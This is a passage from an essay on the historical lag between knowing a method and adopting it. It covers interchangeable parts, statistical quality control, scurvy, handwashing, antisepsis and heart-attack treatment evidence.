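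Springfield took longer with the ordinary musket, which the army needed in far larger numbers. Malone and colleagues date practical interchangeability there to 1849, when workers could harden the lock parts before assembling them. A file barely cuts hardened steel, so the parts had to be very close to their final shape before assembly. Some hand adjustment continued, and a little filing may have gone on until 1931.

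### What caused the delay

Much of the equipment needed to make interchangeable parts did not exist in 1785, or even in 1815, when the US Army's Ordnance Department began its own programme. An armory then received a sample musket to copy, rather than a modern engineer's drawing with each dimension and its tolerance, and had no reliable way to compare the copy with the original. Smithurst dates the first hand-held micrometer, an instrument for measuring small thicknesses, to 1848, and its first sale by an American maker to 1868. The armories used gauges instead, which show whether a part is acceptable without giving its size, but someone had to design dozens of them for each model, make duplicates and check them against each other.

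The necessary machine tools also had to be invented. North probably built the first milling machine, which shapes metal with a rotating cutter, around 1816. In 1819 Thomas Blanchard patented a lathe that carved gunstocks by following a metal model, and by 1826 he had a line of 14 machines that let 17 men do the work of 75.

Deschamps and Blanc had made interchangeable parts largely by hand, without these machines. Malone and colleagues write that working to gauge accompanied machine tools but did not depend on them. Smithurst argues that British contractors could have made interchangeable rifles before 1857 if the government had given them proper gauges. He may be right that gauges would have been enough, but machines made interchangeable parts affordable. Hall's machines were simple enough for boys of twelve to fifteen to run at 35 cents a day, while his skilled men earned $1.75.

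Even with machines, interchangeable guns did not become cheaper than guns the army could buy under contract until the Civil War, more than 40 years after the programme began, according to Malone and colleagues. The historian Merritt Roe Smith, quoted by Brand, puts the total investment at more than two million dollars over 40 years, and thinks only the federal government could have paid for it.

Officers had promised muskets that soldiers could repair in the field, but arsenals and armories went on repairing most small arms until after the First World War. The clearer benefit to the army was quality control. Before about 1820, inspectors relied on their own judgment, and Springfield turned out many muskets with weak bayonets and badly welded barrels. Once there were gauges, managers could pay workers only for parts that passed, and workers no longer depended on an inspector's mood. A private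 firm would have found it hard to justify forty years of spending for this benefit.

Craftsmen resisted in both France and the United States, but they had more power in France. French gun merchants could refuse to supply the state and sell to less strict buyers in the Americas instead, and gunsmiths who rioted had weapons to hand. They objected partly because the reformers openly wanted to replace skilled workers with unskilled ones. Still, Roanne survived their resistance and closed only when Gassendi, an official who disliked the idea, took charge. Gribeauval had died in 1789, 18 years before Roanne closed. In the United States, George Bomford ran the Ordnance Department from 1821 to 1842 and supported interchangeability throughout. If his successor had taken over in 1825 and shared Gassendi's views, historians might now describe the American programme as a failure too.

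### Why private firms were slow to follow

Secrecy explains little of the delay, because the Ordnance Department let private manufacturers copy its methods free of charge and mechanics moved constantly between the armories and private workshops. By 1860 the sewing machine maker Wheeler & Wilson, with a former Colt mechanic in charge of its factory, was producing 25,000 machines a year with interchangeable parts. Its rival Singer built about half as many, largely by hand. Yet Singer dominated the market from the 1870s, and according to Brand it still didn't use interchangeable parts in 1886. It won customers through advertising, lessons and payment by instalments. Buyers cared whether the machine worked, and Singer could pay people to file parts to fit as long as the price covered their wages.

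Some arms makers reached the same conclusion decades later. When Winchester and Remington made the 1914 Enfield rifle for Britain, their workers picked through piles of parts for ones that fitted, much as French locksmiths had done. The US Army insisted on interchangeable parts for its own version in 1917. Malone and colleagues report that one man could then assemble more than five times as many rifles, though the army had to wait for them during a severe shortage. The price also fell, from an initial $42 by one account to about $26, partly because the British contracts had already paid for most of the equipment.

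Private buyers could support interchangeable manufacture without military orders when a product used many identical parts. Kelly and Ó Gráda, in *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions*, trace the main advances in machine tools to Britain in the 1820s and 1830s, where manufacturers wanted interchangeable parts for iron textile machinery. These manufacturers used techniques of exact measurement from the makers of navigational and astronomical instruments. Precision manufacturing therefore also developed outside the American armories, even if the armories' methods led more directly to American consumer goods.

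Those methods reached bicycles in the 1880s and 1890s, and then cars. Henry Ford, who introduced the Model T in 1908, had a stronger reason than Singer to pay for close tolerances, because on a moving assembly line a worker who stops to file a part holds up everyone behind him. Ford also had better equipment. In 1896 the Swedish machinist Carl Edvard Johansson had conceived a set of 103 steel blocks that a toolmaker could stack to make 20,000 lengths, in steps of a thousandth of a millimetre. Ford's toolmakers used the blocks to set their go/no-go gauges, so that gauges in different workshops agreed. (Keeping parts consistent within the tolerance was a separate skill, which factories learned later.) But even Ford didn't make every part of the Liberty aircraft engine interchangeable. He did so only for whole subassemblies, and the manufacturing expert Frederick Colvin praised him for saving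 time and money.

### Was the method known in 1785?

Jefferson saw proof that a skilled workshop could make a batch of interchangeable locks, but Deschamps had already shown this 62 years earlier. Nobody yet knew how to make such locks at an ordinary price, keep gauges accurate through years of use, or get two distant factories to produce matching parts. The costs were uncertain even to Blanc, who expected to undercut the usual price but ended up with locks that cost as much as 30% more.

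The length of the lag depends heavily on which of these achievements counts as knowing the method.

| Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Deschamps's demonstration, 1723 | Practical interchangeability at Springfield, 1849 | 126 years |
| Blanc's demonstration to Jefferson, 1785 | Ford's Model T, 1908 | 123 years |
| Blanc's demonstration to Jefferson, 1785 | Practical interchangeability at Springfield, 1849 | 64 years |
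| Start of the Ordnance Department's programme, 1815 | Practical interchangeability at Springfield, 1849 | 34 years |
| British orders for American machines, 1854 | Interchangeable rifles at Enfield, 1857 | 3 years |

Most of the first 126 years went into inventing a workable method, so that time doesn't count as a gap between knowing how and doing it. Knox's decision to ignore Jefferson was defensible, since no factory had yet supplied an army with interchangeable muskets. Gassendi is harder to excuse because he closed a working factory that produced 10,000 locks a year. That also ended France's best chance of finding out whether the remaining filing and the extra cost would go away.

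The British case comes closest to pure adoption. In 1854 the government ordered machines and gauges from two New England firms for its factory at Enfield, north of London. It also hired James Burton, a former acting master armorer at Harpers Ferry, to set up the machinery, so it acquired much of the tacit knowledge along with the equipment. Smithurst tried the bridle and tumbler from an Enfield lock of 1861 in the factory's surviving gauges, and both fitted. This is a small sample, but he thinks it very unlikely that two hand-fitted parts would have passed by chance.

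## Why did American factories drop statistical quality control and then relearn it?

Statistical quality control uses samples and probability to judge manufacturing processes as well as their products. A worker with a go/no-go gauge can tell only whether a part is acceptable, but samples can also show whether the machine that made it is starting to drift. An American physicist devised the main tool, the control chart, in 1924. American factories used statistical quality control widely during the Second World War, mostly gave it up afterwards, and took it up again from about 1980, after Japanese manufacturers who used it had won over many of their customers.

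### How a control chart works

The physicist Walter Shewhart had the job of interpreting inspection records from the Hawthorne works of Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm. According to the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background*, he saw that old inspection records were a poor guide to future output. No machine repeats an action exactly, so parts always vary a little for many small reasons, which he called chance causes. A worn tool or a bad batch of metal causes extra variation, and someone can find and remove the source, but it is hard to know when to look for one.

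Take the pin from the earlier example, which may measure anything from 5.94 to 5.98 mm. Suppose a lathe, when it is running steadily, makes pins that average 5.96 mm with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.005 mm. The worker would use a control chart like this:

1. Every hour, measure four pins and work out their average.
2. Plot that average on a chart with time along the bottom and a centre line at 5.96 mm.
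3. Draw limits three standard deviations above and below the centre line. As SAS's *The SHEWHART Procedure* specifies, this means the standard deviation of the plotted figure, not of single parts. For averages of four pins it is 0.005/√4 = 0.0025 mm, so the limits are 5.9525 and 5.9675 mm.
4. If the point falls inside the limits, leave the lathe alone. If it falls outside, look for a cause.

According to *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards institute NIST, chance alone puts 0.27% of points outside the limits if the variation follows a normal distribution. If a factory plots one point an hour, that means a false alarm about every 370 hours. NIST calls the choice of limits arbitrary, since it depends on how many false alarms managers are willing to investigate. Later users also look for patterns inside the limits, such as a long run of points on one side of the centre line.

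Leaving the lathe alone matters as much as stopping it. If the worker resets it after every pin to cancel that pin's error, each new pin's error is its own random error minus the previous pin's. This doubles the variance, so the standard deviation is 41% higher (√2 ≈ 1.41) than if the worker had left the lathe alone.

### Passing inspection and reducing variation

The control limits are based on the lathe's output rather than on the tolerance, which is the range the designer can accept. If the lathe's average shifts to 5.97 mm, an inspector with a gauge will still pass about 98% of the pins, but the next hourly average on the chart will probably fall outside the control limits.

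Engineers compare the tolerance with the spread of a steady process using the capability index:

Cp = tolerance width / (6 × standard deviation)

The formula has six standard deviations because nearly all of a normal distribution lies within three on either side of its average. Here are two lathes, both centred on 5.96 mm, with the holes varying as much as the pins:

| | Fills the tolerance | Fills a quarter of it |
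|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.0067 mm | 0.0017 mm |
| Range of nearly all pins | 5.940–5.980 mm | 5.955–5.965 mm |
| Cp | 0.04/0.04 = 1 | 0.04/0.01 = 4 |
| Gap between pin and hole | 0.02–0.10 mm | 0.05–0.07 mm |

According to NIST's *What is Process Capability?*, 0.27% of pins fall outside the tolerance at a Cp of 1. But if each product has 100 such dimensions, 24% of products would have at least one outside its tolerance (1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰).

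The bigger difference may be among the parts that pass. Some of the first lathe's pins nearly jam and others nearly wobble, while the second lathe's pins all turn in much the same way. A factory that only checks whether each part is within tolerance has no reason to make the first lathe as consistent as the second.

Cp also doesn't measure where the process is centred. A lathe with a Cp of 4 would make only bad pins if someone set it to 6.00 mm, though a wrong setting is usually easier to correct than erratic output.

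### A slow start and a wartime rush

At first Shewhart's ideas circulated only in memos within the Bell telephone companies. He published a book in 1931, and Bell engineers promoted the methods through the engineering societies. Still, by 1937 only a dozen or so American mass-production industries used them in normal operation, according to *Introduction Historical Background*. Most engineers thought their own factory was a special case, and few industrial statisticians knew the methods. Shewhart was also hard to follow, which may not have helped. W. Edwards Deming, a government statistician who met him in 1927 and admired him, spent much of his time finding simpler ways to explain Shewhart's work. British firms moved faster, applying the methods to coal, textiles and spectacle glass.

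The war made the American military a huge customer, and Army buyers adopted statistical tables for inspecting samples from each delivery. If a supplier's quality fell below the agreed level, inspectors switched to a stricter scheme and the supplier bore the cost of the rejected lots. The War Department also asked for published standards on control charts, which teachers then used as textbooks, beginning with an intensive course at Stanford in 1942. A national programme followed that offered courses for executives, trained quality staff who then trained others in their own plants, and advised on particular problems. Deming often taught the courses, according to ASQ, the professional society that grew out of them and was formed in 1946 when 17 local groups merged.

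American factories made 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 85,000 in 1943. *Introduction Historical Background* attributes some of the increase to statistical methods, but most of such a large increase must have come from new factories and workers. The tables also applied only to finished lots, so a supplier could satisfy them by removing bad parts, without using control charts during production.

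After the war, manufacturers returned to civilian goods and stopped using the methods, though not everywhere. At Western Electric, a committee led by Bonnie Small published a handbook of statistical quality control in 1956, according to LIMSWiki's *Control chart*. *Introduction Historical Background* doesn't give the number of factories using charts in 1945 or in 1955, so the size of the decline is unclear.

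### Japan, and the argument over Deming

In the popular version, Deming taught quality to Japan. The Japanese Union of Scientists and Engineers invited him to lecture in 1950. He had watched the methods fade in the United States and agreed to come only if he could speak to top executives first. He then trained hundreds of engineers, managers and academics. The union used the proceeds from his published lectures to set up the Deming Prize, which it still awards. *What's Holding Back American Industry?* (Churchman, 1981) says the methods began to show significant results within two years.

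Historians don't agree on how much of this to credit to Deming. Fisher (2009), in *Homer Sarasohn and American Involvement in the Evolution of Quality Management*, describes a "profound lack of agreement" about who did what. Sarasohn, an American radio engineer with the occupation authorities, ran eight-week management courses with Charles Protzman in 1949 and 1950 for communications industry executives, including the founders of Sony. Another American engineer, W. S. Magil, had applied statistical control to vacuum tubes at Nippon Electric in 1946, according to a newsletter quoted in consultant David Hutchins's *Who was really responsible for the Japanese Quality revolution?* Sarasohn recalled that Deming was "our second choice" after Shewhart, who was in poor health.

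Hutchins compiled these extracts to deflate Deming's reputation, and Sarasohn was defending his own work decades later, so neither is neutral. But others have raised doubts too. Joseph Juran, another American who lectured in Japan, wrote in Quality Digest's *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States* that the Japanese would have had their quality revolution without him or Deming. Tsutsui (2001), in *The Way of Efficiency*, questions the assumption that American management ideas reached Japanese industry only after the war.

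The argument over whether Sarasohn or Deming mattered more is mostly about credit. Both taught senior executives, who had a strong reason to listen because their companies' goods had a reputation abroad as cheap junk.

### The return

The price of oil rose from $3 to $12 a barrel after the embargo of 1973, and American drivers began switching to small Japanese cars. They found that the cars were also more reliable. By 1979 American carmakers had lost a large share of their market.

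Electronics firms had a similar shock. In a 1983 article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, T. R. Reid describes a talk that Richard Anderson of the computer maker Hewlett-Packard gave in March 1980. The company had turned somewhat reluctantly to Japanese memory chips because American suppliers couldn't make enough acceptable ones. The Japanese chips cost about the same, passed inspection more often and failed less in use. Three years later, Anderson judged the American chips just about as good.

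In 1980 NBC broadcast a documentary on Japanese industry, *If Japan Can, Why Can't We?*, which made Deming famous in his own country at the age of 79. Ford set up training for its staff and suppliers, much as the War Department had done. A former employee told Quality Magazine that Deming had advised a visiting group from Ford to reduce variation around the target. A vice president then told employees, "I have no idea what that means," but said that Ford would do it.

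### Ford's twenty transmissions

Ford soon had its own example at its plant in Batavia, Ohio. The plant and a foreign competitor built automatic transmissions to the same design, but customers preferred the competitor's. In *Industrial Problem Solving*, a set of statistics course notes, Cherry transcribes much of a video in which Ford's managers explain how they responded. The managers never name the competitor, but other accounts identify it as Mazda.

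Ford's staff took ten transmissions from Batavia and ten from the competitor. They ran them on test stands, took them apart, checked the tightness of the bolts and measured every dimension they could. Batavia's parts conformed very well to the blueprint, but they varied more than the competitor's. The difference was clearest in the valve body, the unit that controls gear changes, where Ford measured the valves, the bores they slide in, the springs and the smoothness of the surfaces. The competitor's parts used about 27% of the tolerance and Batavia's valves used 70%, or Cp values of about 3.7 and 1.4. When an inspector measured one bore on the competitor's ten units and kept getting the same reading, he thought the gauge was broken and sent for a repairman.

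John Betti, a Ford vice president, said that in 31 years in the business nobody had ever asked him to tighten a tolerance, and he had never asked anyone else to. He had aimed to get parts within the specification, while the competitor started with parts that met it and kept making them more alike.

The video includes a chart of repair frequencies, but Cherry gives no figure for the difference. *Forgotten lessons on part-to-part consistency from the 1980’s*, an account of the video by the software company 1factory, says the American-built transmissions were repaired about four times as often.

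One of the managers rightly called the study "a limited 10-piece investigation". NIST advises having at least 50 measurements before estimating Cp, and generally 100 or more. With ten, its formula gives 95% confidence intervals of roughly 0.8 to 2.1 for Batavia and 2.0 to 5.4 for the competitor. The intervals barely overlap, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. The intervals also assume that Ford picked the units at random. Ten transmissions from one day's production, for example, would vary less than ten from a whole year's.

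It is even harder to show that the variation caused the repairs. The competitor's transmissions also had smoother surfaces and fewer metal chips and burrs. Its plant deliberately made the bores slightly large and the valves slightly small, which it could do because they varied so little. Any of these differences might have prevented breakdowns, and the managers don't report whether the transmissions with the most variable parts were the ones that came back for repair.

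The story has also become exaggerated through retelling. Daniels had heard it innumerable times but had never seen the study, and in 1999 asked other quality engineers, in *"Famous" Mythological(?) Studies*, whether it was a myth. In the version Daniels had heard, Ford's parts filled the entire tolerance. One engineer replied with a 1988 textbook's account, in which Mazda's standard deviation was about half of Ford's because Mazda used a more expensive grinder, and Batavia overtook Mazda in early 1987. So the study happened, but it is better evidence that a factory can meet every specification and still lag behind a rival than of how much variation costs.

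Jay Baron, who visited car plants in several countries for a doctoral thesis in the late 1980s, offers some support for the broader idea. He told Design News, for *The Quest for Imperfection* (2005), that roughly 20% of parts in the Japanese plants were outside their specifications. But the parts were consistent, so engineers could adjust the assembly to suit them. He also said that when he told a carmaker's engineers that customers were complaining of leaks in doors built from near-perfect parts, they laughed, because the doors were great by all their measurements.

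### Why the method lapsed

The end of wartime contracts partly explains when factories dropped statistical quality control. A firm that went back to making refrigerators no longer had a customer who demanded statistical inspection. But the military kept its sampling tables and revised them several times, so firms that still supplied it remained under pressure to inspect that way. A firm that was saving money with control charts could also have kept them without any contract.

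The lack of competition explains more. Much of European and Japanese industry lay in ruins, and American firms could sell everything they made. As Open Textbooks for Hong Kong puts it, quality control "was not a high priority" with so little competition. The return of the methods fits this explanation too. Carmakers and chip makers went back to them when they began losing customers, and the chip makers had largely caught up within three years. That quick change once they had rivals isn't explained by what Deming told Reid, that American businessmen were too afraid of looking unqualified to ask questions.

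But Deming argued that the methods cut costs, because a factory spends less on scrapping and repairing bad products. If so, even a firm with no competitors should have wanted them. Perhaps the savings were smaller than he claimed, or managers didn't notice them. Deming told of a brewer who thought faulty cans were no problem because the supplier replaced them for free, and who had never counted the cost of stopping production.

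Managers could easily miss such savings if they left quality to a separate department. Juran saw this in the 1920s at the Western Electric works where Shewhart's methods began. According to a profile in Quality Digest, he tracked down faults and worked out solutions, but nobody used them because his boss said production was not the inspection department's concern. The wartime programme included courses for executives, so some of them had heard the case for the methods, but quality staff did the daily work. Many of these staff were women who left the workforce after the war, taking much of the practical skill with them, and the veterans who replaced them had no training in the methods. Managers saw no sign in their sales that anything was missing.

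## Why do clinicians leave proven treatments unused?

American managers dropped control charts partly because they couldn't see what the charts saved. Doctors and nurses also struggle to see the benefit of many treatments, because a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway. But this doesn't fully explain slow adoption, because the cure for scurvy spread slowly even though people could see it work.

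### Citrus and scurvy

Scurvy comes from a lack of vitamin C. The gums swell, the teeth loosen, and without treatment the patient dies. It was common on long voyages, when sailors ate mostly biscuit and salted meat. They found the cure again and again. In April 1498 Vasco da Gama's crew bought oranges from Moorish traders, and six days later "all our sick recovered their health", according to a record of the voyage quoted in *Vitamin C and Its Role in Periodontal Diseases*. In 1601 James Lancaster, who commanded the East India Company's first fleet, gave lemon juice to the men on his own ship, and they stayed much healthier than the crews of the other three ships. In 1735 the military doctor Johann Kramer advised ships with sick crews to hurry to Portugal for orange juice, according to *Scurvy*, a German history of the disease.

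In 1747, the naval surgeon James Lind divided 12 sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. Only the pair who ate oranges and lemons were cured. In *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) put the probability of such a result by chance at 1.5%. If two of the men were going to recover whatever they ate, the chance that both were in the citrus pair is 1 in 66, because there are 66 ways to choose two men from 12.

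The British Admiralty did not order lemon juice for the fleet until 1795, 48 years after Lind's trial and 194 after Lancaster's voyage. One reason for the delay was that juice was hard to keep fresh at sea. Lind recommended heating it into a thick syrup, a process that destroys much of the vitamin C. But the Dutch had a better method by 1782, when the British captured one of their ships carrying more than 1,200 gallons of lime juice. Gillespie reported in *Observations on the Putrid Ulcer* that this juice proved almost as good as fresh at his hospital in St Lucia. He asked the navy to supply something similar, which he thought far better than malt or "stinking sour krout".

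James Cook, a famous supporter of sauerkraut, relied on it during his voyage of 1772–75 and lost none of his 112 men to scurvy. Lynøe and colleagues blame Cook's prestige for some of the resistance to citrus. Sauerkraut does contain some vitamin C, but Cook also took on fresh food wherever he could, so his voyage couldn't show which measure had worked.

The navy's order didn't settle the matter, because nobody knew what in the juice cured scurvy. In 1800 Thomas Trotter, who had been physician to the fleet and had seen a great deal of scurvy, announced in *Dr. Trotter, on Citric Acid* that crystals of citric acid worked as well as fresh fruit. He was mistaken. The cure is vitamin C, a different acid that chemists didn't isolate until around 1930. In 1859 *Naval Hygiene and Scurvy* credited a polar crew's long freedom from the disease to dry decks, daily sea-bathing and cheerfulness, among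 other things.

The navy had adopted lemon juice without knowing why it prevented scurvy, so it had no way to tell that limes were a poor substitute. From the 1860s it replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, which have much less vitamin C. Few people noticed the difference, because steamships had shortened most voyages. But polar crews got scurvy while taking lime juice, and some doctors concluded that tainted meat was the real cause. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900) called the older explanation, a lack of vegetable food, "an article of medical faith". When Robert Falcon Scott sailed for Antarctica a year later, scurvy was again one of the main medical worries, according to *Nourishing food, clean air and exercise*.

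### What happened to Semmelweis's handwashing

In the popular story, Ignaz Semmelweis proved that handwashing saved mothers' lives and Vienna's doctors ignored him. He was the assistant, roughly a senior registrar, in the First Clinic of the city's main maternity hospital, where medical students examined women in labour after dissecting corpses. Trainee midwives in the Second Clinic did no dissections, and far fewer of their patients died of childbed fever, an infection after birth. In May 1847 Semmelweis made everyone in the First Clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

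Semmelweis's results did reach other doctors. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, translated an April 1849 article by Friedrich Wieger, an obstetrician who had visited the clinic. The article gives a death rate of more than 7% for 1840–46 and 1.27% for 1848. A Paris medical journal replied that the fall could have had a completely different cause, since epidemics of childbed fever came and went.

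That worry was fair, because the First Clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from under 1% to over 22% in 1841, and it was already below 4% in each of the first three months of 1847, before the chlorine washing began. Semmelweis's supporters didn't help their case when they first announced the discovery as a fall from 18% to 2.45%, using two especially bad months as the starting point.

But the critics could have compared the First Clinic with the Second. The hospital assigned women to one or the other by the day they arrived, which Lynøe and colleagues consider close to a randomised trial. The First Clinic's death rate had been much higher for years, but in 1848 the two rates were almost equal, at 1.27% and 1.33%. The authorities had also once swapped the two clinics' wards, and the higher death rate moved with the First Clinic's staff. Ordinary variation in epidemics seems unlikely to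 explain both facts.

Vienna also seems to have kept up handwashing after Semmelweis lost his post in March 1849. Jadraque and Carter (2017), in *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant*, tracked deaths under his successor, Carl Braun. Their figures imply that about 2.5% of women died between April 1849 and the end of 1853, compared with 2.2% under Semmelweis and 13.7% in 1846. Braun wrote that he enforced washing strictly, and the low death rate makes that believable. But the rate reached 9.1% in 1854, just after the period these figures cover. Lynøe and colleagues think the clinic had become half-hearted about washing, as Semmelweis suspected.

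Braun disagreed with Semmelweis's theory that decaying organic matter was the only cause of childbed fever. Doctors at the time thought most diseases had many causes, and Braun listed 30 for this one. Infection from corpses was number 28, and he considered chlorine a useful precaution against it. Many other European doctors adopted chlorine washing while rejecting the theory.

A doctor's theory of what caused childbed fever could affect how well he washed his hands. In October 1847 doctors examined a woman with an infected cancer and then 12 other patients, 11 of whom developed childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that living patients could be a source of the disease too, and ordered staff to disinfect their hands before every examination. A doctor who thought the danger came only from corpses would have had no reason to do this.

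### Anaesthesia and antisepsis

Surgeons adopted anaesthesia much faster. On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient in Boston while a surgeon removed a tumour from his jaw. Surgeons in Paris and London were using ether by mid-December. Within seven years nearly every hospital in the United States and Britain had adopted anaesthesia, according to *Slow Ideas* (Gawande, 2013).

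In 1867, Joseph Lister published his antiseptic method, which used carbolic acid to kill germs on hands, instruments and wounds. Two decades later, a trainee at a Boston hospital found that surgeons soaked their instruments in the acid but barely washed their hands, and operated in coats stiff with old blood. According to Gawande, Lister's advice took a generation to become routine.

Gawande thinks surgeons adopted anaesthesia faster than antisepsis mainly for two reasons. Anaesthesia stopped visible pain at once, while antisepsis targeted invisible germs, and the infections they caused appeared well after the operation. Anaesthesia also made the surgeon's own work calmer, whereas carbolic acid burned the surgeon's hands. He rejects profit and prior belief as explanations, because both methods could attract paying patients and both conflicted with what surgeons believed. Anaesthesia wasn't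 easy to use either. Ether inhalers needed constant adjustment and the wrong dose of chloroform could kill, yet surgeons kept going and created a new specialty to handle anaesthesia.

A surgeon could learn little from trying Lister's antiseptic method once. In Lister's amputations, 16 of 35 patients died before he used antisepsis and 6 of 40 died afterwards. This was a large improvement, but 54% of patients had survived without antisepsis, so one patient's survival was very weak evidence that it worked. A surgeon who tried ether, by contrast, knew within minutes that it worked.

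Lynøe and colleagues dispute this history, describing Lister's method as "rapidly accepted". Lister concentrated on the air above the wound, which suited the old belief that bad air caused disease. The two accounts may differ because they define adoption differently. The Boston surgeons who soaked their instruments had adopted part of the method, so antisepsis spread fairly quickly if partial use counts, but slowly if adoption means keeping germs out of the whole operation. Gawande dates the spread of ether by any use of it, which makes the contrast with antisepsis look somewhat larger than it was.

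| Method | Could one patient show that it worked? | Burden | Accepted theory | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citrus juice | Yes, as a cure | Cost and storage, for the navy | No | 48 years from Lind's trial to the navy's order |
| Ether | Yes, within minutes | Awkward, but made surgery easier | No | Months |
| Chlorine handwashing | No | Extra work before each examination | No | Immediate in one clinic, uneven elsewhere |
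| Carbolic acid | No | Burned hands, slow routine | Disputed | About a generation to become routine |

Doctors adopted ether although nobody could explain how it worked, so they will evidently accept a treatment without a theory if they can see the result. They need a theory, or good statistics, when single patients can't convince them. Visible results weren't enough for citrus juice, which obviously helped a sick sailor within a week, because a ship's surgeon couldn't make the Admiralty buy it. These four famous cases differ in many ways, so they can suggest causes of delay but can't show how much each one matters.

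### Heart attacks and the textbooks

By the 1980s doctors had many controlled trials to consult, so it should have mattered less whether they could see a benefit themselves. In *A comparison of results of meta-analyses of randomized control trials and recommendations*, Antman, Lau and colleagues (1992) checked how well experts had kept up with trials of heart attack treatments. They pooled the results of separate trials, a method called meta-analysis, and repeated this each time a new trial came out to find when the evidence for each treatment first became statistically significant. They then looked up what review articles and textbooks had advised at the time.

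Most heart attacks happen when a clot blocks an artery that supplies the heart, and drugs such as streptokinase can dissolve it. After pooled trials could have shown that clot-dissolving drugs worked, it took 13 years for more than half of experts to recommend them. For drugs that stop clots forming, such as aspirin, the delay was 10 years. The James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* also reports that the 1987 *Oxford Textbook of Medicine* still said the benefits of dissolving clots had not been established.

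The same researchers traced the evidence for streptokinase in *Cumulative meta-analysis of therapeutic trials for myocardial infarction* (1992). The reduction in deaths became statistically significant in 1973, after eight trials with 2,432 patients. The drug lowered the odds of dying by 26%, so if 19 in 100 patients would have died without it, about 15 in 100 would die with it. Another 25 trials, with 34,542 patients, narrowed the range of uncertainty but barely changed the estimate. If the 1973 evidence was sufficient, thousands of patients in the later trials received a placebo or ordinary care when a better treatment was available.

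Boesen and Gluud (2024), in *Intravenous streptokinase for myocardial infarction*, dispute the date of 1973. Eight of the 20 early trials they examined compared streptokinase with heparin, another drug that acts on clotting. Others compared it with a placebo, sugar solution or nothing, and many had weak methods. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If researchers test a useless drug at the 5% level ten times as equal batches of data come in, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%. After correcting for repeated testing and for differences between the trials, Boesen and Gluud found conclusive evidence only in 1985. They doubt even that result, because they think the trials were too different to pool.

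Pooled small trials have misled doctors before. *Misleading meta-analysis* (Egger and Davey Smith, 1995) discusses magnesium, a heart attack treatment that looked "effective, safe, simple" in such an analysis. A trial with about 58,000 patients then found no benefit. Most doctors began to recommend streptokinase only after two very large trials, published in 1986 and 1988, found that it worked.

Whether doctors were slow to adopt clot-dissolving drugs depends on when the evidence became strong enough to act on. Counted from the first landmark trial, the drugs took 18 years to reach 20% of patients, the slowest of Balas and Boren's nine procedures. If doctors could reasonably wait for the large trial of 1986, the drugs took three years to reach that level, faster than any of the other eight procedures. The textbook writers are harder to defend. By 1992, seven years after the pooled evidence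 had met a much stricter statistical test, 14 reviews had still left the drugs out or called them experimental.

Doctors had no such hesitation about lidocaine (lignocaine in Britain), a drug that steadies the heartbeat. Many people who die soon after a heart attack die of ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping. Irregular beats often come first, so it seemed obvious that suppressing them would save lives. DeSilva, Hennekens and colleagues (1981) wrote in *Lignocaine Prophylaxis in Acute Myocardial Infarction* that coronary care units had used the drug for almost two decades, though most of the 15 randomised trials showed no apparent benefit. But when they pooled the trials, they found a significant benefit.

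In a later randomised study, fewer patients had fibrillation with lidocaine than without it (2.0% compared with 5.7%), but more died (9.7% compared with 7.0%). The difference in deaths could be due to chance, and so could the slight increase in deaths across all the trials combined. But by 1990 doctors had been giving lidocaine for more than 25 years without good evidence that it saved lives. According to a separate article from the James Lind Library, large trials in the late 1980s showed that other drugs of this kind raised mortality. Earlier trials had been small and had measured heart rhythm instead of deaths.

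A visible effect and a plausible theory speed up a treatment's adoption whether or not it helps. As with ether, doctors could watch lidocaine work, because irregular heartbeats disappeared from the monitor. If the drug really did raise deaths from 7.0% to 9.7%, it would have killed one extra patient in every 37, but no doctor could have noticed that in a ward where patients were already dying of heart attacks.

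Marketing also affects which practices doctors adopt. Ebell, Shaughnessy and Slawson (2018), in *Why Are We So Slow to Adopt Some Evidence-Based Practices?*, point out that American doctors quickly took up the COX-2 inhibitors, a heavily marketed group of painkillers that worked no better than older ones and harmed some patients more. Most doctors still recommended home blood sugar testing to people with type 2 diabetes who don't use insulin, though trials had found no benefit. No company profits when doctors stop recommending a test, and its makers lose money. Ebell and colleagues also blame habit, the large number of journals, and medical training that teaches students to reason from how the body works. Their paper is an editorial, so it doesn't estimate how much each cause contributes.

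### Do clinicians know better than they act?

In a 2007 study, the economists Jishnu Das and Jeffrey Hammer compared what doctors in Delhi knew with what they did. They questioned doctors about hypothetical patients, then watched the same doctors at work a month later. The doctors did less for real patients than they knew how to do. The gap was wider among public doctors on fixed salaries than among private doctors who charged for each visit. Less qualified private doctors knew less than public doctors but gave better care on average.

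When researchers watch real consultations, the doctors know they are being observed, and their patients may be less ill than the imaginary ones or have a different illness. Sending actors as unannounced patients, as Mohanan and colleagues did in Bihar, removes both problems, and researchers who have done this still found large gaps.

Some studies use only visits by test patients. In *Assessing Community Pharmacists' Management of Acute Diarrhea in Saudi Arabia*, test patients received oral rehydration salts (ORS) in 15.5% of cases, and only 11 pharmacists (5.5%) checked for dehydration. The researchers take this as a sign of poor knowledge, which is plausible, but the visits can't show what the pharmacists would have answered if asked.

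The Indian experiment by Wagner and colleagues also tested reasons for the gap. Some actors asked for ORS, some asked for antibiotics and others expressed no preference. Some of those with no preference said they would buy the medicine elsewhere, so the provider couldn't profit from the choice. The researchers also gave providers in half of the towns a six-week supply of ORS. They combined the size of each effect with how common each barrier was, and found that mistaken beliefs about patients explained far more of the underprescribing than ORS shortages or profit did.

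These are average effects, and they vary a lot between providers. Free supplies raised the provision of ORS by 7 percentage points overall but by 17 points at clinics that sell medicines themselves. Removing the profit had no effect overall but raised prescribing at pharmacies by 9 points. A programme for pharmacies therefore has to address financial incentives, though one for doctors who only write prescriptions may not need to.

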